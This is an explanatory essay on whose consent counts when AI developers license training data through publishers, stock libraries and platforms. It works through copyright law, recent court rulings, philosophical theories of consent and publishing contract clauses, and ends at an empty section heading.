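# Whose Consent Counts in Licensed AI Training Data, and Whether It Reflects Creators' Wishes

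## How a creator's work reaches an AI developer through a licence

Licensed training data is text, images, sound or video that an AI developer copies, with permission, to train a model. Developers sell some of the resulting models as "ethically sourced" on the basis of that permission. It usually comes from an intermediary, a company such as a publisher, stock-photo library, record label or web platform that stands between the developer and the creator who wrote the article or took the picture. The creator may have signed a contract with the intermediary many years before the AI deal, and may never hear about the deal.

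To train a model, a developer copies and stores a very large collection of works, then runs it through the model in small batches. A language model predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the correct word slightly more probable next time. For a typical image generator, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model can remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. After enough repetitions, the parameters hold the statistical regularities of the whole collection and sometimes near-copies of particular works. The finished model runs without the collection, so a creator who later withdraws a work from the collection does not change models already trained on it.

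AI developers can copy a great deal of material from the open web without paying anyone. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, explain that some developers pay for licences anyway because a licence gives them lawful access to more reliable data, lowers their legal risk, and supports their public claims about ethical AI. They put the number of content deals at about 280 as of April 2026. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI's later agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Stock libraries also appeal to developers because their pictures come with captions and keywords, which pictures scraped from blogs often lack.

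Developers go to intermediaries because there are too many creators to negotiate with individually. Jurcys and Fenwick quote President Trump, who said in mid-2025 of paying for every article and book that "you just can't do it, because it's not doable". As a claim about individual negotiation, this is hard to dispute, since no developer is going to contact the makers of fifty million photographs. One contract with a stock library avoids the problem, but it saves effort mostly because nobody asks the photographers.

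### Who controls a work

In nearly every country, copyright arises automatically when someone writes, photographs or records something original. It is a set of exclusive rights, of which the right to make copies matters most for training. The rights holder for a given use of a work is whoever legally controls that use.

The creator is normally the first rights holder, with the major exception of work done for an employer. US law treats the employer as the author of what its staff produce as part of their jobs, and British law makes the employer the first owner of the copyright unless the contract says otherwise. A newspaper's staff photographer therefore usually has no legal right to grant or refuse permission to use their photographs, for AI training or anything else.

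Other creators give up control by contract, to widely varying degrees. An assignment transfers the copyright itself, so an essayist who has assigned an essay needs the new owner's permission to reprint it. Under an exclusive licence, the creator keeps the copyright but gives one licensee the sole right to some use, and so cannot offer that use to anyone else. A non-exclusive licence lets the licensee use the work while the creator remains free to license it to others. If the creator's contract allows it, a licensee may also grant permission to third parties through a sublicence. Stock libraries rely on sublicences. A photographer licenses a picture to the library, which then licenses it to an advertising agency.

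An intermediary that grants a training licence acts either as the owner (through assignment or employment) or as a licensee with power to sublicense. In either case, the creator does not have to sign anything.

Creators who transfer the right to authorise uses of their work can still keep a right to be paid for those uses. A Belgian law of 2022 gives authors and performers who have assigned their rights a claim to payment from streaming and content-sharing services. They cannot waive or transfer this claim, and collecting societies (bodies that license many people's works together and distribute the fees) exercise it for them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), summarised the view of Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's independent advisers, that EU law does not in principle rule out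 separating the two rights, but that some of the detailed Belgian rules break EU law. The Belgian right concerns streaming and sharing services rather than AI training, but it shows that who may permit a use and who gets paid for it are separate questions, even when a training deal settles both at once.

An opt-in arrangement includes a work only if the creator agrees, while an opt-out arrangement includes it unless the creator objects. The default matters for creators who have no firm view or don't hear about the choice in time, and in a library with hundreds of thousands of contributors that may be most of them. *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, quotes Mark Nottingham, a long-standing participant in the body that sets internet standards, on Europe's move towards opt-out. He says rights holders formally keep the same capability, but the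 change is "a significant practical shift in power".

### One photograph, 2012 to 2024

Here is an invented case, with nothing exotic in it. Marta, a freelance photographer, takes a picture of a ferry landing in fog.

In 2012 Marta uploads the picture to a small stock site and ticks a box to accept the contributor agreement. The agreement gives the site a non-exclusive licence, lets it sublicense the picture "for any lawful purpose" and transfer the agreement to a successor, and entitles her to 30% of each fee. Both she and the site expect the customers to be magazines, web designers and tourist boards. She could not have foreseen an image generator even if she had studied every line, and neither could the site's lawyers, because nobody was selling one.

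In 2016 a larger company buys the site under an agreement between the buyer and the site's owners. Marta gets an email with a new logo. She doesn't agree to anything that day, but the successor clause she accepted in 2012 already covers the sale. She can find out who the buyer is and close her account if she dislikes the answer. But she has no way to learn what the buyer will want to do with the library in seven years, and the buyer probably doesn't know either.

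In 2019 the company adds a clause to its terms that lets it use contributors' files "to develop and improve products and services, including through machine learning". It emails its contributors and gives them thirty days; under the new terms, anyone whose pictures are still up after that has accepted. Marta's picture is still up. She may have read the email and not minded, or it may have gone to an address she had stopped using, and the company's records look the same in both cases. If she had read the clause carefully, she would most likely have taken it to mean better search results or automatic keywords, and that may be all the company meant in 2019.

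In 2023 the company sells an AI developer a training licence for the whole library, for three years and a fixed fee. Executives on both sides sign, with lawyers beside them, and for the first time in the story the people agreeing know that the pictures will train an image generator. Marta is not one of them. She may read about it in the trade press. Whether she gets any of the fee depends on how the company decides to treat revenue that does not come from the sale of any particular picture. (Her 30% was a share of each sale, and this is not obviously a sale of her photograph.)

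The developer copies the image of the ferry landing along with everything else, trains its model, and starts selling it in 2024 as ethically sourced. An advertising agency subscribes, partly because of that label. The agency can know that a licence exists, but it probably cannot read it, and it cannot see what Marta ticked in 2012. Adobe's Firefly is the best-known real model trained in part on a stock library.

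Marta deliberately agreed only once, eleven years before the use in question, and her later silence counted as a second agreement. If she had taken the picture as a newspaper's employee, nobody would have needed to ask her even in 2012. If she had assigned the copyright, she could not have taken the picture down in 2019, even if she objected to the new clause. Because she granted only a non-exclusive licence, she could have removed it then and kept it out of the 2023 delivery, and she could also have licensed it to a rival AI developer herself. If the company had written to her in 2023 to ask about this one use, and treated no reply as a refusal, she would have known what she was agreeing to.

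### What a refusal is worth without a licence

Suppose Marta had never uploaded the photograph to a stock site and had put it only on her own web page, where a developer might copy it. If that copying is lawful, her refusal to license does little more than keep her work out of the licensed collections. If it is unlawful, she can enforce her refusal, at least in principle. As of late 2026, whether such copying is lawful is still unsettled on both sides of the Atlantic.

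In the United States, the argument is about fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", giving the material a new purpose or character), the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California ruled on generative models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. Both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The US Copyright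 Office had similarly said that May that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not.

The first appeals court to rule, by contrast, rejected the fair-use defence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal-research company (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the reasoning. Ross's contractors had written about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with graded passages from court opinions. They based the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court found 2,243 of the headnotes protected by copyright. Ross argued that its use was different in kind because it never showed users a headnote. The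 judges focused on what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a competing tool for the same purpose, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

Ross's system returned passages from existing opinions and wrote no text of its own. The court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, so it would be a mistake to read the ruling as a decision about chatbots. Westlaw's staff editors wrote the headnotes, but Thomson Reuters owned them and won the case. The ruling strengthened the owner's legal position and did not depend on what the editors thought about training.

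As of mid-November 2026, the larger American test was pending before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in the combined suits of the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides had asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outside parties. Writers' groups are on opposite sides, with the Authors Guild suing and the Authors Alliance filing in support of OpenAI and Microsoft. In a separate California case over song lyrics, the judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair-use defence at one hearing (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) and called its arguments "slippery" at another (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

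The European Union has a written exception instead. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive allows copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. A rights holder can exclude a work by reserving the right in a suitable form. The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers training a generative model, but on 3 November 2026 it received advice from Advocate General Szpunar in a case that a Hungarian web publisher, Like Company, had brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised that the exception does as a general rule permit training. He was stricter about chatbots that fetch a news article while answering (retrieval-augmented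 generation, or RAG) and repeat its wording recognisably.

This advice gives developers weaker support than it sounds, because it does not bind the court. Szpunar also thought the training questions were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he recommended that the judges decline to answer them. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warns that on such points he will sometimes "express a provisional view only".

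If the developers' reading prevails, a developer could buy one copy of a US novelist's book, scan it and train on it even if the novelist had refused a training licence. In the EU, a refusal would count for more if the rights had been properly reserved, a power the directive gives to the rights holder. The uncertainty also makes agreement harder to interpret. A photographer who expects developers to use her pictures anyway may accept a small fee as better than nothing, so her signature is poor evidence that she is happy for the training to happen.

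### Two separate questions

Who is entitled to consent to training is a separate question from whether the consent a developer obtained matches what creators want. Contract and copyright law largely settle who has the legal power to consent, but whether that power is enough is a moral question. What creators want is a question of fact that no contract can settle. Marta might be delighted that her photo of the ferry landing helped to train a model, even though nobody asked her. Another photographer might own every right in his work and license it for training because he needs money for rent, yet wish that the whole industry would stop.

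People who favour stronger consent rules sometimes treat creators and rights holders as the same. Brookings argues that requiring developers to get opt-in consent from rights holders would strengthen the idea that creators have the final say over their work. It would do so for a self-published novelist, but a developer that wanted to use a staff photographer's work would have to ask the newspaper.

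## What makes consent valid, and whether a rights holder can give it for the creator

Consent, in the sense philosophers study, is an act that makes it permissible for someone to do a thing that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. For example, a neighbour would wrong Marta by walking into her kitchen uninvited. The encyclopedia article *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) describes consent as releasing people from duties, so Marta's invitation releases the neighbour from a duty to stay out. For a training licence, it therefore matters whether the developer has a duty to the creator not to train on the work and, if so, who can release the developer from it.

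Philosophers developed much of this theory for doctors and medical researchers, and not all of it applies to photographs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* repeats the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's remark that someone who dislikes the house an architect built for them can move, but nobody can move out of their body. The entry also notes that property rights seldom require anyone to explain things before a deal. The buyer of a second-hand bicycle, for example, doesn't have to tell the seller where they plan to ride it. But the entry suggests that consent has to be more robust when an intervention is risky or controversial, and when the person asking has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Training on one photograph carries little risk for the photographer, but it is controversial, and the company asking for consent profits from getting it. The right standard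 for training is probably less strict than the one for medicine but stricter than the one for selling a bicycle.

### What consent is, and what resembles it

Consent covers certain people and a certain kind of action. In an example from Manson's *The Scope of Consent*, a woman lets one person into her home. Her consent doesn't let anyone else in, and it doesn't allow that person to kiss her. She keeps her right to shut people out and makes one limited exception to it.

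Wanting something to happen is different from consenting to it, so even if Marta would have welcomed the 2023 deal, she didn't consent to it. Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires behaviour or only a mental attitude. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, holds that people consent through behaviour that expresses their will. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that the attitude is enough even if nobody else learns of it. This disagreement matters less for licences, because a creator who has never heard of a deal has no attitude towards it, and a developer can't inspect the attitudes of creators who have.

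Silence is sometimes consent, but merely putting up with something isn't. A patient who sees the needle and stretches out her arm has consented without a word, because everyone in the room understands the gesture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some bioethicists call presumed consent a fiction where no such convention exists. Its defenders can answer that they only mean the person would have agreed if asked, but that is a prediction about what someone wants, and it can be wrong about any particular person. When Marta left her picture up for thirty days in 2019, her silence was consent only if she knew that the company would take it as a yes.

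Use of a work can be legally authorised without the creator doing anything. Manson contrasts personal consent with an official's permission to build a house. The official's power comes with the job and must be used according to the planning rules, whereas someone can lend a camera on a whim. The executive who signs a training licence for a stock library is closer to the official. A signed form can also lack moral force even if its wording is correct. Manson imagines someone who signs away a prize motorbike under threat of death, and compares the form to a forged theatre ticket, which names a show but entitles nobody to a seat.

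### When consent is valid

Consent is valid when it actually lifts the duty. The usual conditions are that the person is competent to decide, knows enough and decides voluntarily, and that the act falls within what they permitted. Competence rarely causes trouble for training licences, since most people who sign publishing or stock-photo contracts are capable adults. (Teenagers who post stories and drawings on web platforms are an exception.)

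Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand for their consent to be valid. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require only that the person understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party wants permission for. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, puts more weight on the conduct of the person asking. In one example, a patient who is unwilling to become sterile signs a consent form for prostate removal after his physician fails to mention that the operation will make him sterile. The physician can't rely on that signature, because physicians have a duty to put patients in a good position to decide, and the breach of that duty explains why the patient agreed. The same principle covers threats, since a person who frightens someone into agreeing has also breached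 a duty to them.

Voluntariness is harder to define. Coercion is usually defined as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, also rules out exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage, a standard that many publishing contracts might fail. Two patients described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate the problem with going that far. One is poor and can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. The other is rich, and the only drug that will save her has nasty side effects. Neither has a decent alternative, yet nobody thinks the rich patient's consent is void, so it is hard to see why a lack of alternatives alone should void the poor patient's.

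One proposed revision is that an offer undermines consent when the offer itself unfairly removes options. By that test, a new stock site that pays badly is making an ordinary offer, but a site that already holds ten years of a photographer's pictures and sales history is making something closer to a threat if it tells her to accept a training clause or lose them.

Unjust pressure can also produce preferences that support effective consent, according to the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026). The post describes Holt, who never wanted a child, has one to escape social and material penalties, and finds that the experience changes them. An illustrator who took up AI tools because clients insisted, and has since come to like them, may be in a similar position.

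Most of the argument about training licences concerns the scope of consent. Manson discusses biobanks, which store blood and tissue samples for research that nobody has planned yet. A donor can consent broadly to research without knowing the projects. But broad consent has limits, and it doesn't allow the biobank to sell the data or pass it to the police or insurers. According to Dougherty, those limits depend on the evidence about how to interpret what the person did. For Marta's 2012 agreement, that evidence includes the phrase "for any lawful purpose", which is very broad. It also includes her 30% share of each fee, which suggests customers who each want a picture to show people.

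Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?* that European data-protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and lets the person withdraw it at any time. That law covers personal data, and they acknowledge that permission in copyright may work differently.

### The view that the rights holder's consent is enough

On this view, the creator gave someone else the power to decide, and whoever now holds that power may use it. The argument depends on the assumptions that a creator can hand over such a power, that creators do so freely, and that the power they hand over covers training.

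People cannot sign away some powers. A person can't become a slave by contract, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the right to leave a clinical trial may be similar. Bioethicists also disapprove of patients giving a doctor unlimited discretion. An obvious objection is that these examples involve people's bodies and liberty, whereas people routinely give up property permanently, as when they sell a house.

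Lawmakers don't treat a transfer of copyright as complete. An author in the United States can usually take back a copyright 35 years after transferring it, and in 2026 the Authors Alliance, a group of authors who write mainly to advance knowledge, asked a federal appeals court to protect that right. Many countries also let authors object to distortions that harm their reputation, even after a sale. But neither right gives the author a say over each new use while someone else holds the copyright.

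It is more doubtful that creators hand over the power freely. The blog net.wars reports an argument by the writer Cory Doctorow about sampling, the reuse of fragments of recordings in new songs. He argues that after campaigners succeeded in making samplers get permission, labels began requiring musicians to sign over their sampling rights, and the labels keep the royalties. A defender of the labels could return to the two patients and say that a musician with one bad offer still makes a choice. That may be enough for the contract to count as consent, but it is poor evidence that musicians want labels to control sampling. A new right over AI training might not help creators either, because labels could require them to sign that over too.

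The assumption about training is the easiest to attack, because so many creators signed before anyone sold generative models. But a sale differs from a permission. Someone who sells a house needn't foresee what the buyer will do in it, because the seller no longer has any right over it. The same is true of an essayist who has assigned her copyright. Marta kept her right and granted a non-exclusive licence, which is only an exception to it. The view therefore works fairly well for outright assignments by creators who understood them, but badly for old licences with a catch-all phrase that an intermediary later applies to something new, although courts have their own ways of reading such phrases.

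### The view that the creator has to agree too

People who think the rights holder's signature isn't enough can argue that training is a new kind of use, that authors have a lasting interest in their work, or that the finished AI product competes with it.

The novelty of a use does not by itself show that consent was invalid. Manson points out that all consent involves ignorance. A patient who agrees to a blood test permits the nurse to use a syringe made in Scotland, even if she doesn't know where it was made. Manson also argues that consent can be valid even when the missing information would have changed the person's mind. In Manson's example, a woman sleeps with a man who then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known he would do this, but her consent was still valid.

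What novelty can do is change who should have told whom, and when. The stock site couldn't tell Marta in 2012 what it didn't know itself. In medicine, ignorance that comes purely from the early state of the science doesn't usually spoil consent. By 2023 the company did know, and it could have emailed her, as it had in 2019. So she has a modest complaint about 2012 and a much better one about 2023. (Dougherty would allow her more. On that account consent can also fail because the person was badly placed to give it, even if the other side could have done nothing to help.)

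The appeal to an author's lasting interest fits how many writers talk. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 writers in North America, who spoke of respect for writing as skilled labour and of a human element of embodiment and emotion that AI can't replicate. But authors also have an interest in hostile reviews, parodies and bad school essays about their books, and nobody thinks this interest gives them a veto.

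The reply is that training on a work, unlike reviewing it, produces a machine that can imitate it. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks, though the same model could later produce hate speech or political endorsements in that voice. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, a 2026 paper by Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI, adds that many artists don't want models to use their signature style, which copyright is unlikely to protect. This argument is strong for the voice actor and for an illustrator whose name people type into prompts, but weak for one picture of a ferry landing among millions of others.

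The law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024) argue in *Consent and Compensation* that AI firms use creators' work without asking and then displace those creators in the market. The Authors Guild argues in *AG to Copyright Office Require Consent and Compensation for AI Training* that all training on copyrighted works should require both consent and payment, and warns of "profound financial and cultural harm".

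However, competitors don't normally need each other's consent. According to Ohio State University Libraries, Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint in *Bartz* to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would cause "an explosion of competing works". In reply, *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) distinguishes training from the Google Books project. Google scanned books to build a search index that directed readers to them, while developers copy works into training sets to produce substitutes for them. Such substitution is plausible, since *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers preferred the writing of a model trained this way to that of expert humans.

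An illustrator loses the same commissions to an AI model whether or not the developer trained it on their pictures. Competition is therefore a better argument for helping illustrators in general than for letting each of them veto the use of their own pictures. Vetoes would do more if enough illustrators used them together, but that is closer to a strike than to individual consent. Pasquale and Sun propose a right to opt out and a levy on AI providers. The levy would go to copyright owners, though Pasquale and Sun acknowledge in a footnote that many creatives have transferred their copyrights.

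### The view that nobody has to agree

Consent releases someone from a duty, so it matters only where an act would otherwise wrong someone. In *Consent in Clinical Research*, O'Neil (2018) treats whether a study would otherwise infringe participants' rights as the main consideration in deciding if it needs consent. By the same reasoning, training an AI model does not require consent if it wrongs nobody.

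One argument that training wrongs nobody is that it resembles reading. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) makes this comparison in a critique of a University of Virginia protocol for archives. The protocol's core rule is "No access without control", and it would let an archive demand the destruction of a model trained on its holdings. The essay replies that scholars also absorb facts and ideas they aren't expected to trace to a source, and that libraries don't turn away students who cite badly. Authors Alliance's brief in the Ross case compares intermediate copying to an artist's sketches of a famous painting.

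*Unsettled Law* (2024) objects that the scale is quite different. Books3, a well-known training set, holds nearly 200,000 books that its makers copied without permission, while a person who copied every book they read in a lifetime would rarely get past a few thousand. Humans are also far less likely to memorise long passages. The Authors Alliance answers that courts can deal with memorisation by applying their existing test of "substantial similarity" when a model outputs a near-copy. Scale alone doesn't make a harmless act wrong, unless the harm appears only when many such acts add up.

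The comparison between training and reading has another weakness. Authors have no veto over who reads their work, largely because readers are people whose freedom to read and think matters in its own right. A company that copies files to build a product isn't exercising that freedom. Its customers might be, and so might researchers, but then the argument depends on what the public gains from the model rather than on whether training resembles reading.

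The argument from public benefit is stronger. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* holds that technological progress matters as much as creative progress to the purpose of American copyright. The Authors Alliance (2023) told the US Copyright Office that licensing was "neither desirable nor practicable", because the datasets are very large, most rights holders might be impossible to find, and no suitable body exists to run a licensing scheme. There are also precedents for acting without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, and that US review boards can waive consent for some research with minimal risk.

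In those precedents, though, an elected government or a review board makes the decision, while a developer that relies on public benefit decides for itself whether its use is justified. Defenders of training can reply that courts and legislatures do oversee it, through fair use and the European mining exception. That reply is reasonable in principle, but the law is still unsettled. The practical argument is a good reason not to demand a signature from every untraceable blogger, but it is weak for a stock library that already sends its contributors emails and payments.

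A developer who thinks nobody's consent matters also cannot consistently market a licensed model as ethically sourced, because on that view the licence brings legal safety and better captions but has no ethical value. A developer who uses the label concedes that somebody's consent counts, and still has to say whose.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a novelist says for years that she does not want AI trained on her novels. She dies without a will, and a nephew inherits the copyrights and licenses all the novels for training. He is legally entitled to do so. But the usual reason for accepting a rights holder's consent in place of the creator's is that the creator chose to hand over the decision, and she made no such choice. That reason would apply if she had left him the copyrights in a will, knowing his views on AI training.

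Doctors follow a refusal in an advance directive even after the patient can no longer repeat it, and they turn to a proxy when there is no directive. The novelist's nephew isn't her proxy, because he owns the books and may decide in his own interest. How much the dead can claim is open to doubt. On organ donation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy weighs a huge benefit to the recipient against a far smaller harm to the deceased. But leaving eleven novels out of a training set doesn't deprive anyone of an organ, so there is less reason to override her refusal. The nephew's consent to the use of his own property is real, but a developer that presented it as hers would be making a false claim.

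When two historians write a book together, one may want to license it for AI training while the other refuses. US law generally lets either co-owner grant a non-exclusive licence alone and share the proceeds, whereas British law requires both to agree. The moral answer presumably doesn't depend on which country's law applies. If the developer has a duty to each author, neither author can release it from its duty to the other, so it should not train on the book if either refuses.

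This is tolerable for two historians but much harder for the people behind a pop song. Hutiri and colleagues list those who may hold rights in a single track: several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers, and perhaps another artist whose work it samples. Collaborators can avoid the deadlock by agreeing at the start that one of them, or a majority, will decide. The argument from transfer then works as intended, because each of them knowingly gave the power to someone they chose.

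Suppose a staff reporter joins a newspaper in 1998 and learns in 2025 that it has licensed its archive for AI training. She never owned the copyright, so a defender of the newspaper has to argue that she took the job on terms that let her employer decide how to use her work, and that her salary paid her for it. That seems right for most uses. The fact that AI training is a new use doesn't strengthen her objection much, since employees rarely expect a say in what an employer does with their work twenty years later. If she fears that the product will replace her, typesetters had the same fear about computers, and their natural recourse was a union. She has a stronger complaint if the model writes columns in her recognisable style or attributes to her things she never wrote, because accepting a salary in 1998 doesn't obviously amount to consent to either.

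If a fishing community has sung a song for two centuries and nobody knows who wrote it, anyone is free to use the song, though a record label may own a recording and can license that. Hutiri and colleagues note that communities may not regard folk and struggle songs as individual property, and that their collective custodianship can conflict with exclusive ownership. With no known creator to ask, a developer who wants the community's consent before using the song has to find someone with the authority to give it.

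People can have a complaint about the use of a work that none of them owns, but individual consent is the wrong way to address it. The view that nobody has to agree seems easiest to defend for such works, yet even the Authors Alliance accepts that archivists have obligations to the communities and donors who entrusted records to them, and that specific material with specific risks sometimes calls for restrictions. A song that a community sings only at burials might call for them, unlike a drinking song that every tourist knows.

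### Four questions to ask about a licence

Anyone can ask the following questions about a training licence without first deciding which view is right. People who trust rights holders to decide need the answers to know what the creator handed over. People who think training needs no consent still need them to judge whether a label such as "ethically sourced" is accurate.

1. Did anyone ask the creator? Someone has to put a choice to them and let the answer determine what happens. A notice that treats silence as a yes passes only if it reached the creator and they understood what silence would mean.
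2. Did the creator know enough to decide? They should know that a company will train a model on the work, what sort of model it is, what they will be paid, and that a later withdrawal won't change models already trained. They don't need to know how training adjusts parameters, any more than the patient needs to know about the syringe.
3. Could the creator refuse without penalty? Missing out on the training fee doesn't count as a penalty, because the fee is the price of saying yes. Losing a book contract or a sales account that they would otherwise have kept does count.
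4. Did the question concern this use? Agreeing to machine learning for better search results doesn't cover an image generator. Agreeing to one model for three years may not cover its successor.

Agreements will often pass on some questions and fail on others. Marta's 2012 agreement passes on the first and third, since the site asked her and had no leverage over her, but fails on the other two. The 2019 notice does worse, because refusing would have meant taking down pictures that could still earn her money. The 2023 deal fails on the first question.

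## What publishing contracts and platform terms say about AI training

An intermediary can grant a training licence only if its contract with the creator gives it the power to do so. Contracts from before 2023 hardly ever mention AI training, so a publisher or platform that claims this power has to rely on general phrases such as "in all forms and media". Most publishing contracts are private. Outsiders can read only the clauses that somebody posted or that ended up in court, so nobody knows how common each wording is.

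### Trade book contracts

A trade publisher sells novels, biographies and cookbooks to general readers. In the usual American trade contract, the author keeps the copyright and gives the publisher an exclusive licence to publish the book in print, as an e-book and often as an audiobook. The contract also lists subsidiary rights, such as translations, magazine extracts and abridgements, which the publisher may sell to other companies, sharing the fee with the author. Another clause usually reserves to the author every right the contract doesn't grant.

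The subsidiary rights in a publishing contract are a publisher's best basis for claiming a training right. Some contracts include "other digital" or "other electronic" rights, and according to the Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors*, some publishers have argued that these phrases cover training. The Guild disagrees, arguing that a trade contract is a licence to publish and that training a model isn't publishing. Each subsidiary right lets another company put the book, or part of it, in front of readers, which a developer training on the book doesn't do. The Guild adds that "other electronic" clauses typically require the publisher to consult the author, or get the author's approval, before granting a licence. A publisher may therefore have to involve the author even if the phrase does cover training.

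The Guild campaigns for authors and is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. But its lawyers review members' contracts, and it reports that it knows of none that lists training as a subsidiary right. Regina Brooks, president of the US literary agents' association, agrees with the Guild in Publishers Weekly's *Book Biz to Big Tech Pay Up Then We Can Make Up* (2025), saying that rights belong to the author unless the author has "particularly granted" them. Friedman's *AI Licensing for Authors* reports that the five biggest trade publishers have so far behaved as if they agree too. Their behaviour is only modest evidence about the law, because a publisher that wants an author's next book has a reason to ask permission even if its lawyers think it doesn't have to.

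The Authors Guild concedes in its question-and-answer page, *AI Licensing*, that most contracts do give publishers rights over some AI outputs, such as summaries and abridgements. It also accepts that RAG, in which a chatbot looks up the book while answering, falls "more squarely" within the publisher's subsidiary rights. This is consistent with the Guild's main argument, since a RAG system does put the text in front of a reader. A novelist with a standard contract may therefore control training but not a deal that lets a chatbot summarise the novel.

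### Academic and educational contracts

Academic and educational publishers often take the whole copyright. Authors Alliance's *What happens when your publisher licenses your work for AI training?* (2024) quotes a typical clause, which gives the publisher the entire copyright in the work "in all forms and media". Because this clause assigns the copyright, the publisher owns it and can license the book for AI training even if the contract doesn't list training among the rights granted. The Alliance concludes that publishers can often license works for training without asking authors.

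The Authors Guild first resisted this conclusion and then largely accepted it. In July 2024 it argued that even where a publisher had obtained the full copyright, training went far beyond what anyone intended, and that clauses about technologies "now or hereafter known" did not apply (Authors Guild, 2024). In a later statement, which TAA's *Authors Guild Releases Statement on AI Licensing for Authors* (2024) dates to 12 December, the Guild acknowledged that an author who has assigned the copyright legally keeps only the rights that the contract specifies. It still called licensing without the author's permission unethical and unfair. The December position is better because the scope of "hereafter known" matters when a publisher holds a limited licence, but one that owns the copyright generally doesn't need the phrase.

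Some academic contracts leave the copyright with the author but give the publisher broad rights. Martin Paul Eve (2024), a professor of literature and publishing at Birkbeck in London, quotes a contract that licensed Routledge "to make a copy available in any format worldwide on a non-exclusive basis". Academics angry about AI deals were calling for a boycott of Routledge at the time, and Eve told them to read their contracts. He argues that the clause doesn't limit the copies to human readers and already covers digital indexes and search engines, which he considers no different from AI. He suggests that a trained model could even count as a "format", a mathematical version of the book combined with many others. He doesn't know whether authors are right to be morally outraged, but he thinks they have no case under the contract.

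The suggestion about formats is a stretch, because nobody can read the book in a model's parameters. Eve's point about readers is stronger, but a training deal involves more than handing over a copy. Even if Routledge is free to give a copy to anyone, it doesn't obviously follow that it can authorise the recipient to make further copies for the recipient's own product. The sentences Eve quotes don't mention sublicensing.

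Cambridge University Press's contracts give it the right to make derivatives, which are new works based on an existing one, such as translations or films. In Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing*, an interview from March 2025, Ben Denne, the director of the press's academic books programme, said the press thought this clause "technically does cover us for this kind of work". He suspected that other publishers had reached the same conclusion. But he said nobody who signed those contracts knew the technology was coming, so the press decided to treat AI licensing as needing additional consent and wrote to its authors to ask for it.

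The derivative reading is open to an objection from US copyright law. A derivative work has to contain some of the original's protected expression, and a model trained on many books may contain nothing recognisable from most of them. A publisher could reply that a right to make derivatives implies a right to do the necessary copying, or that the model's outputs are the derivatives. No court has had to choose between these readings in a dispute between an author and a publisher over training. Cambridge at least applies its reading consistently. Denne said the press would treat AI use as needing a derivative licence, so an open-access licence that forbids derivatives would not permit it.

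Cambridge's standard contract for new books now includes an AI licensing clause, which Cambridge removes if the author asks. Authors who sign this contract can at least read the clause and know roughly what AI is, but a first-time author who is anxious to be published may not realise that the clause is negotiable.

A publisher may no longer own the rights it is licensing, even when the contract is clearly worded, because many contracts let authors take back their rights when a book goes out of print or sells too few copies. When Cambridge, Oxford and Sage sued Georgia State University over digital copies of their books, the court dropped 16 of 74 alleged infringements because the publishers couldn't document their ownership, according to the Authors Alliance's 2024 article. The publishers had chosen these works for the lawsuit, so they are unlikely to do much better with an entire catalogue.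 The Alliance is sceptical of very large training deals for this reason.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

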